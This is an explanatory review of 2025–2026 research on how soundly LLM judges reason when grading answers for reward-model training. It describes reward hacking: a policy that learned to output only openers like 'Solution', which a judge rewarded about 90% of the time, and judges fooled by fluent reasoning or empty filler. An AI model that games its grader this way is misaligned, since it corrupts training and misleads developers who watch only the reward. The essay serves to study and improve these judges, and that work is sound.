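In February 2026, two groups published measures of how sound a judge's reasons are. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, introduced one called rationale consistency. The team had GPT-5 split experts' comments on 1,000 HelpSteer3 comparisons into separate, concrete points, and kept comparisons with three to seven points. The judge under test listed its reasons, usually five, before giving its verdict. Another model then scored how fully each of the judge's reasons covered each expert point, from 0 (missing, contradicted or too vague) to 1 (fully covered).

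Let s(i, j) be the score of the judge's reason j against expert reason i. For one comparison,

consistency = max Σ s(i, j) / (number of expert reasons),

where the sum runs over matched pairs and the maximum is over all ways of pairing the two lists so that no reason is used twice. Rationale consistency is the average of this figure over all comparisons. Without the one-to-one rule, a single broad complaint, such as that an answer ignores the request, could count as a match for every expert reason at once.

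One comparison involves a request for short advertisements for "Tips", about playing a game in advance to relieve stress, with a 100-character limit. The experts preferred answer B. They noted that answer A left out the product name, used hashtags, which do not suit ads, and exceeded the limit. They also noted that answer B failed to mention playing in advance.

OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini, both from 2025, correctly chose B, so an accuracy test would give both full marks. The reasons shown for o3-mini were that B labelled its ads as under 100 characters, used emoji and separated its versions clearly. It accepted B's label without checking the length of either answer, and it matched none of the four expert points. The larger model, o3, found that A broke the limit, that A never named the product and that B left out the idea of playing in advance. It missed only the point about hashtags, so it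 scored 3/4.

Wang and colleagues call this failure "deceptive alignment", by which they mean only that a model is right for the wrong reasons, as o3-mini was in the advertising example. In AI safety, the term normally refers to a model that has aims of its own and behaves well during training to hide them. Nothing in the example suggests that o3-mini was hiding anything.

Of 19 models, almost all from 2025, the best recovered only about 40% of the experts' reasons. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro scored highest. Although o3-mini chose the right answer about as often as o3, its score on reasons was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash was likewise nearly as accurate as Gemini 3 Pro but scored well below it on reasons.

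The ranking does not seem to depend much on which model does the matching. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced the Qwen model as grader, the scores hardly changed (R² = 0.983). Rankings were also similar on 207 creative-writing comparisons with different human annotators (rank correlation of 0.85).

The 40% is harder to interpret because nobody knows how many of one expert's reasons a second expert would recover. The lists pool comments from several annotators and keep only criticisms, so a judge gets no credit for correctly praising the winner. Some points, like the one about B in the advertising example, criticize the winning answer and so cannot explain the verdict. The experts' points can also depend on how they read the request. The advertising request did not specify whether 100 meant characters or words, and A's first ad is under 100 characters without its hashtags. Rationale consistency is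 therefore better for comparing judges than for estimating what share of their reasoning is sound.

### Similar accuracy, different reasons

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, working at the AI company StepFun and Tsinghua University, introduced the second measure. It looks only at correct verdicts:

spurious correctness = correct verdicts with a failed rationale / all correct verdicts.

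Gemini 3 Pro decides whether a judge's rationale fails by comparing it with a reference rationale. It picks out the factors that decided the comparison in the reference, then gives a yes or no on whether the judge's rationale explicitly identifies them. If the reference faults an answer for a calculation error and the judge faults the same answer for its tone, the judge's rationale fails. A vague remark that one answer is more detailed also fails.

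The results below are for models from 2025 on HelpSteer3. "Thinking" means that the model reasons at length before it writes its judgment.

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Spurious correctness |
|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.9% | 24.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 77.5% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5 | 77.5% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5, thinking | 76.0% | 11.7% |
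| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.4% | 15.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 79.9% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% |

Accuracy varies by about six points across these judges, while spurious correctness varies more than tenfold. Thinking lowered spurious correctness for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and also for a small Qwen3 model, from 44.8% to 34.9%. For DeepSeek-V3.2, spurious correctness rose with thinking on this dataset and on the two others Lai and colleagues tried. They describe thinking as a marked improvement and do not discuss this exception. One untested possibility is that the thinking version works out the right reason but leaves it out of a shorter written judgment, so the measure counts a sound verdict as spurious.

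The top two rows matter most for training. RRM-32B is a judge trained to reason about preferences, and Qwen3-14B is a general model less than half its size. What Lai and colleagues call the fidelity score is a judge's accuracy multiplied by its share of sound rationales, which gives the share of all comparisons that it gets right for an accepted reason. The score is 0.747 × 0.41 = 30.6% for RRM-32B and 0.741 × 0.60 = 44.5% for Qwen3-14B.

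Lai and colleagues used each judge to train a copy of the same policy, the 2025 model Qwen3-8B. For each prompt, the judge compared the policy's answer with a fixed answer from another model. The policy received +1 if the judge preferred its answer, and −1 if the judge did not or the answer was too long. Rewards rose steadily under both judges. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B also kept improving on separate tests of general chat, science, programming and instruction following, but the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse on them.

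One would expect this if RRM-32B often rewarded surface features and the policy learned to produce them. But the two judges also differ in size and training, so the comparison cannot show that bad reasons caused the collapse.

In a broader analysis of seven judges, the fidelity score on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of 0.95 with the average performance of the policies trained with them, compared with only 0.37 for plain accuracy. Much of that gap comes from one judge, RRM-32B. Without it, the correlations recalculated from the published scores are 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for accuracy. This small sample suggests only that checking reasons can reveal a bad training judge that accuracy does not reveal, and accuracy may work nearly as well among judges of a similar kind.

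### How far to trust the reference

Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest spurious correctness of any judge on all three datasets, but it also wrote or compiled the reference rationales and graded whether the judges' reasoning matched them. Its lead means little, because a model's reasoning is likely to match its own account of why an answer is better. On PPE-Preference, a collection of human preferences, Gemini 3 Pro was right only 62.7% of the time, less often than most of the other judges, yet just 1.6% of its correct verdicts counted as spurious. The comparison between RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B is more trustworthy, since neither belongs to the Gemini family.

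The source of the references also differs between datasets. For HelpSteer3, Gemini 3 Pro merged human experts' comments. For RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference, it had only the label showing which answer had won and was prompted to justify that result. It had to produce a reason even if the label was wrong or the choice was a matter of taste, and a judge could then fail for not giving the same reason. This may be common on PPE-Preference, where even the strongest 2025 judges agreed with the label only about 60–70% of the time.

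Lai and colleagues checked the grading against human judgments on 53 correct verdicts by Qwen3-14B on HelpSteer3 and found close agreement, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.90. Like the grader, the annotators judged whether the rationale agreed with the reference, so the check could not reveal a bad reference.

A judge may also have a good reason that the reference lacks, which is an even harder problem. Suppose a program crashes on empty input and exposes a password. If the reference mentions only the crash and the judge mentions only the password, the judge has found a serious flaw and still fails. Lai and colleagues accept that this can happen but think it is rare, because strong models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro seldom fail. GPT-5's results give this view some support, since a different company made the model that wrote the references. But strong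 models could also agree because they explain things in similar ways, and their agreement does not show that weaker models' reasons are bad whenever they differ from the reference.

The measured rate of spurious correctness depends heavily on the method. On HelpSteer3, Lai and colleagues put Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate at 12.4%. The earlier study, which compared rationales directly with the human experts' comments, put it at 26.1%, even though Gemini 2.5 Pro itself did the matching. The two studies used different matching rules, and neither figure should be treated as the true rate.

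Doing without references makes it harder for a grader to tell whether a rationale is sound. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* tested this on a small sample of 49 rationales, which the researchers had labelled by hand as sound or flawed. When asked directly whether each rationale was sound, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the labels 73% of the time and GPT-5 mini 49%. When the models compared each rationale's core arguments with a human's, agreement rose to 92% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 86% for GPT-5 mini.

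### What outcome-only training does to the reasons

In several experiments, training judges with an outcome reward that ignores the rationale made their rationales worse. Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone, and its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5% while its spurious correctness rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. The same training did less harm to Qwen3-8B, whose spurious correctness fell from 45.8% to 44.6% on HelpSteer3 and rose by one or two points on the other datasets.

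Wang and colleagues found a similar decline. The rationale consistency of their judge, built on a 2025 Qwen3 model, fell from 0.25 to 0.21 during outcome-only training. On creative writing, which was not part of the training, it fell from 0.24 to 0.17. A second judge, also rewarded for its reasons, improved equally fast at choosing the right answer, so a developer watching only the outcome reward would have seen no difference between the two judges.

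The share of the judge's reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 17.8% before training to 62.0% after outcome-only training. Reasons that pointed to a specific error gave way to remarks such as "the code has a logical error", with no location given. Wang and colleagues infer that the judge stopped checking carefully because doing so earned little extra reward, and kept relying on easier cues.

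In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, outcome-only training also narrowed the judge's vocabulary. Its critiques contained 1,633 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 4,436 for a judge also rewarded for matching human critiques. The first judge favoured words like "comprehensive" and "clear", while the second used "unusable", "incorrect" and "unrelated" more often.

An earlier experiment on a different task fits this pattern less well. In *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to check answers sentence by sentence against supporting documents. The judge first assessed whether a sentence agreed with the documents, then reasoned about whether it was true. A sentence can seem to agree with the documents and still be false. If a document says that the novel *1984* was published in 1949, an answer that it was written in 1949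 looks well supported, but Orwell wrote it in 1948.

Ma and colleagues first trained the judge on worked examples. Reinforcement learning on correctness alone then made it worse at finding false sentences and at spotting the worst answer. Adding a reward for the intermediate step helped it only with spotting the worst answer. The judge improved at both tasks once they also gave it extra reward for catching errors. About 87% of their data was labeled "correct", so much of the damage probably came from a reward that made approving everything a good strategy, rather than from neglect of the reasoning.

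### Rewarding the rationale as well

Wang and colleagues multiply two rewards:

reward = rationale reward × outcome reward.

The outcome reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The rationale reward is average precision, a measure from search engines that gives more credit for matches near the top of a list. Suppose the experts gave four reasons, and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them. The share of the judge's reasons that match is 1/1 after the first reason and 2/3 after the third, so the reward is (1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42. If the matches came fourth and fifth, the reward would be (1/4 + 2/5) / 4 = 0.16.

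In the group of four judgments, suppose the two sound ones each receive a reward of 0.42. The lucky one receives 0 because none of its reasons match, and the other receives 0 because its verdict is wrong. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.21, so GRPO gives the sound judgments a weight of +1 and the other two −1. This makes the lucky judgment less likely, whereas outcome-only training would have made it more likely.

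With this reward, the judge's rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 rose from 0.25 before training to 0.37. On creative writing it rose only from 0.24 to 0.25, so most of the improvement did not carry over to new material. The accuracy gains did carry over to JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons in reasoning and knowledge, where the larger judge scored 82.0%, compared with 75.7% for outcome-only training. A policy trained with it also did better at creative writing, winning 69.1% against 62.0% in an automatic comparison.

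The judge's training must reward both the rationale and the verdict. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the rationale alone, the judge wrote reasons that matched the experts' but gave verdicts that did not follow from those reasons.

A gentler version, in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, gives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and adds a bonus if the rationale matches a human's. With a bonus of 1, the four judgments receive rewards of 2, 2, 1 and 0. The correct verdict with the unmatched rationale then gets a weight of −0.30, while the wrong verdict gets −1.51. Giving some credit for a correct verdict alone seems sensible if the human's rationale may have missed a valid reason.

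R-Align gives the judge a reward of 1 if its verdict is correct *and* a grader accepts its rationale, and 0 otherwise. Because Gemini 3 Pro would have been too expensive to run throughout training, Lai and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b as the grader, with reference rationales that Gemini 3 Pro had written beforehand. After R-Align training, the 14-billion-parameter judge's spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 was 29.2%, compared with 40.0% before training and 46.9% after outcome-only training. Its accuracy was also the highest of the three, at 76.3%.

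The reference problem is worse here because training and testing used the same kind of reference and the same standard of agreement. Part of the drop may have occurred because the judge learned to explain itself as Gemini does. The policies provide a more independent test. Averaged over eight benchmarks, the policy trained with the R-Align judge scored 61.7, compared with 59.4 for the outcome-only judge and 59.1 for the untrained one. With the 8-billion-parameter judges, the scores were 59.7, 57.6 and 58.1 respectively, so outcome-only training had made that judge slightly worse to learn from. The gains were uneven, and on a test of precise instruction following, the policy trained with the smaller R-Align judge fell from 32.0 to 26.9.

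### Checking a rationale without a reference

DeCert, which Sun and colleagues published in October 2026, doesn't use reference explanations. It still requires being told which answer is better, but it assesses the rationale as an argument, on three points.

*Soundness* measures whether a rationale's claims are true and its steps follow logically. A language model breaks the rationale into claims and checks each one against the answers. A conclusion can score no higher than the weakest claim it depends on, so a valid inference from an invented fact scores low.

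*Coverage* measures whether the rationale addresses the issues that matter. Another model reads the request and the two answers, but no rationale, and lists up to six important issues. DeCert then matches these issues one to one with the judge's claims, much as Wang and colleagues match reasons, and gives less credit for claims that failed the soundness check.

The third score, *decision support*, measures whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict. Each criterion has a weight, which for programming is 0.40 for correctness, 0.25 for following instructions, 0.20 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. DeCert counts any criterion the rationale leaves open against the verdict. If the rationale establishes that A wins on correctness and instructions and leaves the other two open, the margin is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30, and the score is (1 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.65. If it establishes only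 that A wins on correctness, the margin is 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 and the score is 0.40.

The overall quality is the geometric mean of the three scores, so a rationale that fails completely on one of them gets zero:

quality = (soundness × coverage × support)^(1/3).

Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a question about how long light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Answer A correctly gives about 6.62 hours. Answer B gives about five minutes because it divides by 3,600 where it should multiply. Two rationales favour A. One identifies the conversion error and scores 0.944 for soundness and 1 for both coverage and support, for an overall score of 0.98. The other treats five minutes as correct and favours A for its simpler presentation. It also scores 1 for support, because its stated reasons favour A, but it scores 0.232 for soundness and 0.5 for coverage, for an overall score of 0.49.

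When all the sampled judgments of a comparison are correct, outcome-only GRPO learns nothing from them. DeCert takes the best and worst rationales from such a group and, if the gap between them is large enough, trains the judge to prefer the better one. In an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024, adding these pairs to outcome-only training raised the share of comparisons that the judge got right in both orders. The share rose from 46.7% to 52.9% on RM-Bench, a test with subtle errors and misleading style, and from 39.1% to 42.6% on JudgeBench.

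The rationales improved as well. After DeCert training, the Llama judge less often repeated claims that an edit had made false (11.1% of cases, down from 34.0%). The share of reasons whose conclusions did not follow fell from 21.5% to 3.3%. DeCert-trained rationales also matched the human experts' reasons better, which is useful evidence because the training had not used any expert reasons. But vague approval remained common, at 25.1% of reasons, down from 35.0%.

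Coverage is the weak part of the score. Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, to list the key issues in 500 comparisons. It found 29% of the issues that humans had identified, and its F1 score was also 0.29. The larger GPT-4o did only slightly better, at 0.33. A rationale can therefore get a perfect coverage score and still miss what a human expert considers decisive. In a separate test, the researchers deliberately damaged sound rationales. The overall score dropped noticeably for 92.0% of rationales with reversed verdicts and 89.5% of those with invented facts, but for only 67.4% of those with key issues removed. It also dropped for about a fifth of those where the only change was added details that were true but irrelevant.

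Sun and colleagues note that a judge may give a better rationale without having used it to reach the verdict, although the improved consistency between orders suggests that the judge's choices changed too.

### Whether the extra reward is worth its cost

Human explanations are expensive, so a developer who wants to reward good reasons may have to train on less data. In *EnGRICH* (October 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues had 60,000 labelled comparisons, but only 12,000 came with human critiques. A judge trained for rationale consistency with Wang and colleagues' method could use only those 12,000. With a small Qwen3 model from 2025, it averaged 65.9% over seven benchmarks, the same as outcome-only training on all 60,000. With Gemma 3 12B, also from 2025, it averaged 66.6%, slightly below the 67.4% for outcome-only training.

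One can read this as a success, because the judge matched outcome-only training with a fifth of the data. It also means that the large gains in the original experiments depended on having human reasons for every example. Predicting the bonus where no human critique existed, as *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* proposed, did not help much either, scoring 66.3% and 67.2%. Li and colleagues ran these comparisons to promote their own method, so they may have set up the older methods less favourably.

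Their method, EnGRICH, uses the human critiques to train a second model that lists the points a good critique should cover. This model then writes such lists for the other 48,000 comparisons, and a checker marks each point in the judge's rationale as matched, missing or wrong. With m, u and e as the numbers of each,

rationale score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e),

so a wrong statement costs more than an omission. A correct verdict earns 1 plus a share of this score. When every judgment in a group is wrong, the judge also gets a second try with the list of missed points, but without the right verdict. The judges reached 69.2% and 70.3%.

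Removing the rationale score while keeping the second tries raised the share of correct verdicts with unreliable critiques from 17.1% to 25.8% in the Gemma judge. Average accuracy fell by only about two points. Rewarding the rationale score therefore mostly improved the judge's reasons, and a leaderboard based on verdicts would show little of that improvement.

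## Whether judges notice broken steps in the reasoning they grade

The answers a judge grades often include reasoning, such as the working for a mathematics problem. If the judge misses an error in that reasoning, its verdict won't account for it, and in training the policy will be rewarded for a broken argument. The judge can miss the error because a correct final answer or fluent writing makes the argument look sound.

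### Damaging a sound solution on purpose

Researchers measure how often judges overlook errors by adding an error to only one part of a sound solution. A good judge accepts the original and rejects the flawed copy.

*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) uses a problem about Henry's 60-mile bike trip. He stops first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. How far does he ride between the stops? A sound solution subtracts 20 from 60 to get 40, then 15 from 40 to get 25.

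In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (September 2026) tested whether judges notice broken steps. They were auditing CoT-Pass@k, a metric that counts a problem as solved only if at least one of k attempts has both a correct answer and reasoning that a judge approves. They took 720 correct solutions to school and competition problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese, and made four damaged copies of each. Three reasoning judges ruled on every version three times, and the majority ruling counted. Two of the judges, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6, date from 2026. The third, R1-distill, is a small 2025 model and the metric's original judge.

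The table applies the same edits to Henry's solution and gives the share of the 720 solutions that each judge accepted.

| Version | Henry's solution | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 60 − 20 = 40; 40 − 15 = 25; answer 25 | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed midway | 60 − 20 = 41; 40 − 15 = 25; answer 25 | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | 60 − 20 = 40; answer 25 | 85% | 92% | 87% |
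| Only the final answer changed | 60 − 20 = 40; 40 − 15 = 25; answer 26 | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Wrong answer used throughout | 60 − 20 = 40; 40 − 15 = 26; answer 26 | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number partway through a solution had no measurable effect on any judge. Changing the final answer made V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 reject most solutions, but both were more lenient when the working matched the wrong answer. Both were evidently better at detecting mismatched numbers than false calculations.

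The judges must have considered more than whether the working agreed with the answer, because V4-Flash still rejected three quarters of the solutions that used the wrong answer throughout. The size of the error also mattered. Qwen3.6 accepted 71% of these solutions when the wrong answer was within 1% of the right one, but only 26% when it was more than double the right one.

A single altered number could be considered a typing mistake rather than broken reasoning, and Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether later steps depended on it. It could also be hard to spot, because the typical solution ran to 12,000 tokens or more on four of the five problem sets. However, the prompt explicitly asked for calculation errors, even when the final answer was correct. The judges also overlooked the change in the school exam solutions, which were typically about 3,700 tokens long.

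With Qwen3.6 as judge and 64 attempts per problem, requiring approved reasoning lowered the share of problems solved by 19.7 percentage points for models from 2024, but by only 4.1 points for models from 2026. Taşaltı and colleagues conclude that the judge now adds almost nothing to a check of the final answer. Yet Qwen3.6 rejected 38% of the older models' correct solutions, compared with 5% of the newer models', so it was responding to something in the reasoning. The audit cannot show whether the newer models reason better or only write more convincingly.

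### Bad arguments with correct answers

Sun, Yeo and colleagues built their main test from 1,001 solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. They created the flaws in four ways: removing a necessary fact from the problem, shuffling the steps, deleting an essential step, or having a language model write a circular argument. Nine reasoning models graded the solutions from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as noticing the flaw.

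All nine models could solve at least 94.7% of the problems themselves. But they gave full marks to many solutions that reached the right answer through broken reasoning: 74.8% for OpenAI's o1 (2024), 48.4% for GPT-5 (2025), 21.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 16.6% for Claude Fable 5, which did best. When the answer was also wrong, every model detected an error at least 97.4% of the time.

To test whether the correct answer was why four open-weight models from 2025 had accepted broken solutions, the researchers raised the final answer in those solutions by one. Between 50.5% and 87.3% of the verdicts changed to a rejection, depending on the model. When the researchers left the text alone and replaced only the model's internal activations for the answer, 52.2% to 85.6% of the verdicts changed. The models were right to reject a wrong answer, but the reasoning had been broken all along, so the correct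 answer must have been why they had accepted these solutions.

The models' written reasoning also supports this. They often solved the problem first, found that the answers matched, and then approved the steps or invented an excuse for them. A classifier applied to gpt-oss-20b's activations gave the wrongly accepted solutions about a 50% chance of being sound at the start of the model's reasoning and over 80% by the end. Some rise is expected because the group contains only solutions the model went on to accept, but the reasoning clearly did not correct the error.

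It is debatable whether some of the "broken" solutions are broken. In one problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The circular solution surrounds the answer, 20 trucks, with invented principles, but it also includes a check that 20 trucks and twice as many cars add up to 60 vehicles. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks because of that check. Sun, Yeo and colleagues count this as a failure because the solution asserts the answer without deriving it. Shuffled solutions can also consist entirely of correct calculations. But the grading instructions said to give such solutions a 1, so a judge that gives full marks has at least failed to follow the instructions.

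The researchers also recruited 195 American adults, who solved 80.8% of the problems and noticed 74.5% of the broken solutions. This gap between solving and grading was much smaller than for most of the models. But the adults saw only grade-school problems, while the models also graded harder problems and did worse on them.

### Illogical steps in short solutions

Judges do better when the solution is short and they know where to look. *C²-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) started with 450 solutions, with a median length of 13 steps, in which human annotators had marked every step as correct. A language model then rewrote one step in the middle of each solution so that it no longer followed, for example by changing "add 19x" to "subtract 19x".

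In the first task, three judges from 2025 read the solution as far as the rewritten step and decided whether that step followed. The reasoning model o4-mini caught 92.0% of the illogical steps and wrongly flagged 10.4% of the original ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 caught 94.7% but flagged 29.6% of the originals. GPT-4.1 caught 82.7% and flagged 11.4%.

Edits that changed only numbers were among the easier ones for o4-mini, which caught 93.1% of them. It caught 81.1% of moderate rewordings, though there were only 37 of these. The illogical steps it accepted contained fewer mathematical symbols than the ones it caught, which suggests that a false equation is easier to check than a false claim in words.

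The second task was to read the whole solution and name the faulty step. o4-mini reported an error in 94.2% of the damaged solutions, but also in 40.4% of the sound ones. It correctly identified the faulty step in 68.0% of the damaged solutions. The other two judges reported errors in about half of the sound solutions, so their high detection rates partly reflect a tendency to report errors in any solution.

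These results seem to conflict with the audit, in which judges almost always overlooked changed numbers. The most likely explanation is that judges had more to search in the audit, where they had to find one number among thousands of tokens. In the first task of C²-Faith, the judge knows which step to check, and in the second it has about a dozen candidates. The edits also differ. Mittal and Arike had each step rewritten specifically to break the logic, whereas the audit changed a number picked at random.

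### Missing steps

A missing step leaves no false statement to find, and a judge able to solve the problem can fill the gap without noticing. All nine models in Sun, Yeo and colleagues' test did poorly at detecting deleted steps, although they mostly recognized circular arguments. When the 2025 model DeepSeek R1 graded a version of Henry's solution without the second subtraction, it noticed that the solution never mentioned the 15 miles. It then assumed that the student had done the subtraction "internally" and called the omission minor.

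*LogicGraph* (2026) describes a similar case in formal logic. A solution derived a conclusion from two facts without citing the rule that connects them. An automated proof checker rejected the step, but the language-model judges accepted it. A teacher might let the omission pass, but a judge that is supposed to verify a proof should not.

Mittal and Arike tested whether judges notice missing steps by deleting between 10% and 70% of a solution's middle steps and asking the judges to score its completeness from 0 to 4. With 70% deleted, the average scores were still 2.91 for o4-mini, 2.95 for GPT-4.1 and 3.29 for DeepSeek-V3.1. The reference score, which GPT-4.1 gave after seeing the full solution and a list of the deleted steps, was 2.17. No human checked the reference scores, so they are better evidence that the judges scored too generously than of the size of the error.

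Filler can also disguise a missing step. *FluffInjector*, a 2026 benchmark, replaces 25–40% of a solution's steps, including necessary ones, with empty commentary. A typical replacement is a remark that it is time to check the signs, with no actual check. The number of steps and the final answer stay the same. GPT-4.1 accepted 37.43% of these solutions. SmartRM, a judge trained on the benchmark to look for continuity between steps, accepted only 2.68%. Because its training used the same kind of damage, SmartRM may have learned to recognize filler, and it might do worse on a solution that simply skips the step.

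### Fluent reasoning behind a wrong answer

Fluent reasoning can also lead a judge to accept a wrong answer. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had judges grade answers to factual questions with and without the reasoning that produced them. The judges gave their verdicts without writing a rationale, so the results may not apply to reasoning judges.

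Only 23.2% of the answers in one set were correct. The 2025 model Qwen3-8B accepted about 50% of the wrong answers when it saw them alone, and about 86% when it also saw the reasoning. When Claude Sonnet 4.5, also from 2025, saw the reasoning, its acceptance of wrong answers fell from about 29% to 8%, but its rejection of correct answers rose from about 9% to 44%. Even the stronger judges accepted more answers when a more capable model, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote the reasoning.

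Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements at the start of the reasoning to separate the effect of fluency from that of truth. The answers stayed the same, but the share that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, accepted fell from 48.6% to 18.4%. It accepted 23.4% when the inserted statements were false, so the interruption seems to have mattered more than the falsehoods. Both affected Qwen3-8B, whose acceptance rate fell from 91.0% to 61.0% with true statements and to 47.6% with false ones.

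### Models that score steps without writing a rationale

Process reward models score each step of a solution. Most output only numbers, so they are not reasoning judges, but early evidence about broken reasoning came from them and from similar models that score whole solutions. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (February 2025) found that these models' scores barely changed when the question was removed. The scores changed much more when the numbers in the question no longer matched the solution, or when part of the solution was missing.

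Removing the question also had little effect on how well the models chose answers. When one of these models picked the best of 16 solutions, it got 66.5% of problems right with the question and 66.1% without it, compared with 64.4% for a single unselected solution. Xu, Dong and colleagues concluded that such models check whether a solution is coherent, not whether it solves the problem. However, the models may still have been able to check the latter, because a worked solution usually repeats most of the information in the question.

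A year later, *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) found a less uniform pattern when it paired solutions with unrelated questions. Skywork's process reward model typically lowered its score by about 0.8 on a 0-to-1 scale, while Qwen's kept its score high. Rewording hardly affected either model, but both missed many false assumptions inserted into the reasoning, a weakness that a policy trained on their scores can exploit. These tests with missing or swapped questions covered only models that write no rationale.

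Sun, Yeo and colleagues gave their broken solutions to four specialized grading models. Two were process reward models from 2025 that output only numbers. The third, GenPRM-7B, also from 2025, writes out a check of each paragraph, and the fourth, Jev, scores the solution as a whole. The four models caught 74–91% of circular arguments but only 18–49% of solutions with a deleted step. They also rejected 10–21% of sound solutions, so a detection rate of 18% is little better than no detection.

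Step scorers may miss a gap partly because every remaining step is correct, so no step deserves a low score. Sun, Yeo and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the training data is another cause. Developers often label a step by having a language model continue from it several times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. A capable model can fill a gap as it continues, so the step after the gap gets a good label.

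### The cost of stricter checking

Making judges check every step more strictly would catch more errors but also produce more false alarms. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a language model that looked for faulty steps flagged 53.0% of 117 honest, correct solutions over small slips. It also passed 14.7% of 109 solutions that reached the right answer by a shortcut, such as finding a number by trial and error when the problem was meant to test mathematical analysis. Every step of such a shortcut can be correct, so a judge has to check both that each step follows and that the method answers the problem.

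Better prompts may help judges notice errors without a larger model. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested models on human-graded proofs with naturally occurring errors instead of planted ones. Smaller open models were at most about 10% less accurate than frontier models, though up to about 25% less consistent, and every model's accuracy depended on the prompt. With better prompts, Qwen3.5-35B matched Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of the failures in the other tests may therefore come from the wording of the prompts, particularly in C²-Faith, which used a single prompt for each task.

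## Empty answers accepted as correct

In 2025, Zhao and colleagues found that widely used judges approved answers containing no solution. They discovered the problem when one of their training runs failed.

### A training run that collapsed

The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 2024, was learning to answer 30,000 questions. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with a reference answer and rewarded the policy if it judged that the two agreed. During training, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only phrases that would normally introduce a worked answer, such as "Solution".

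Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. It replied to 94% of them with the same two-word heading, and nearly all its other replies were promises to work step by step. Qwen2.5-72B marked about 90% of these replies correct, so a developer watching only the reward would have thought the training had gone well.

The policy probably started giving empty answers by accident. Worked answers often begin with such a phrase, so a policy will occasionally write one and stop. If the judge rewards that reply, training makes stopping early more likely. A reply with no content also has no mistakes that could lead the judge to withhold the reward.

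### Ten empty responses and twelve judges

To test whether other judges had the same weakness, Zhao and colleagues wrote ten fixed responses. Four were just a blank space or a punctuation mark. The other six were openers, three in English and three translations of "Solution" into other languages. They submitted each response as the complete answer to every question in five benchmarks: GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic), MATH (high-school mathematics), AIME (olympiad-level problems) and two collections of general questions. Each judge gave about 180,000 verdicts.

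Every judge had the reference answer, and the prompt for the general-purpose models instructed them to answer NO if a solution was unclear or incomplete. A judge could therefore have scored perfectly without knowing any mathematics, by noticing that the solution contained no answer.

The table gives the false positive rates from this 2025 test. The average covers all ten responses and all five benchmarks, and the worst case is the highest rate for any one response on any one benchmark.

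| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM 32B | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| Master-RM 7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |

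Omni-Judge, General-Verifier and Multi-sub RM are specialized models that other groups trained to grade answers against references. The two Master-RM judges are the repaired ones, which Zhao and colleagues trained.

A low average acceptance rate can hide a serious weakness. General-Verifier rejected most of the ten responses almost every time, but accepted one opener on 87% of the AIME problems. The judges also failed on different benchmarks. In 2025, o1 accepted 17.6% of empty responses on GSM8K and 0.4% on AIME, while Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 4.7% on GSM8K and 28.2% on AIME. A developer who tested o1 only on AIME, or Claude 4 Sonnet only on GSM8K, could have concluded that the judge was nearly safe.

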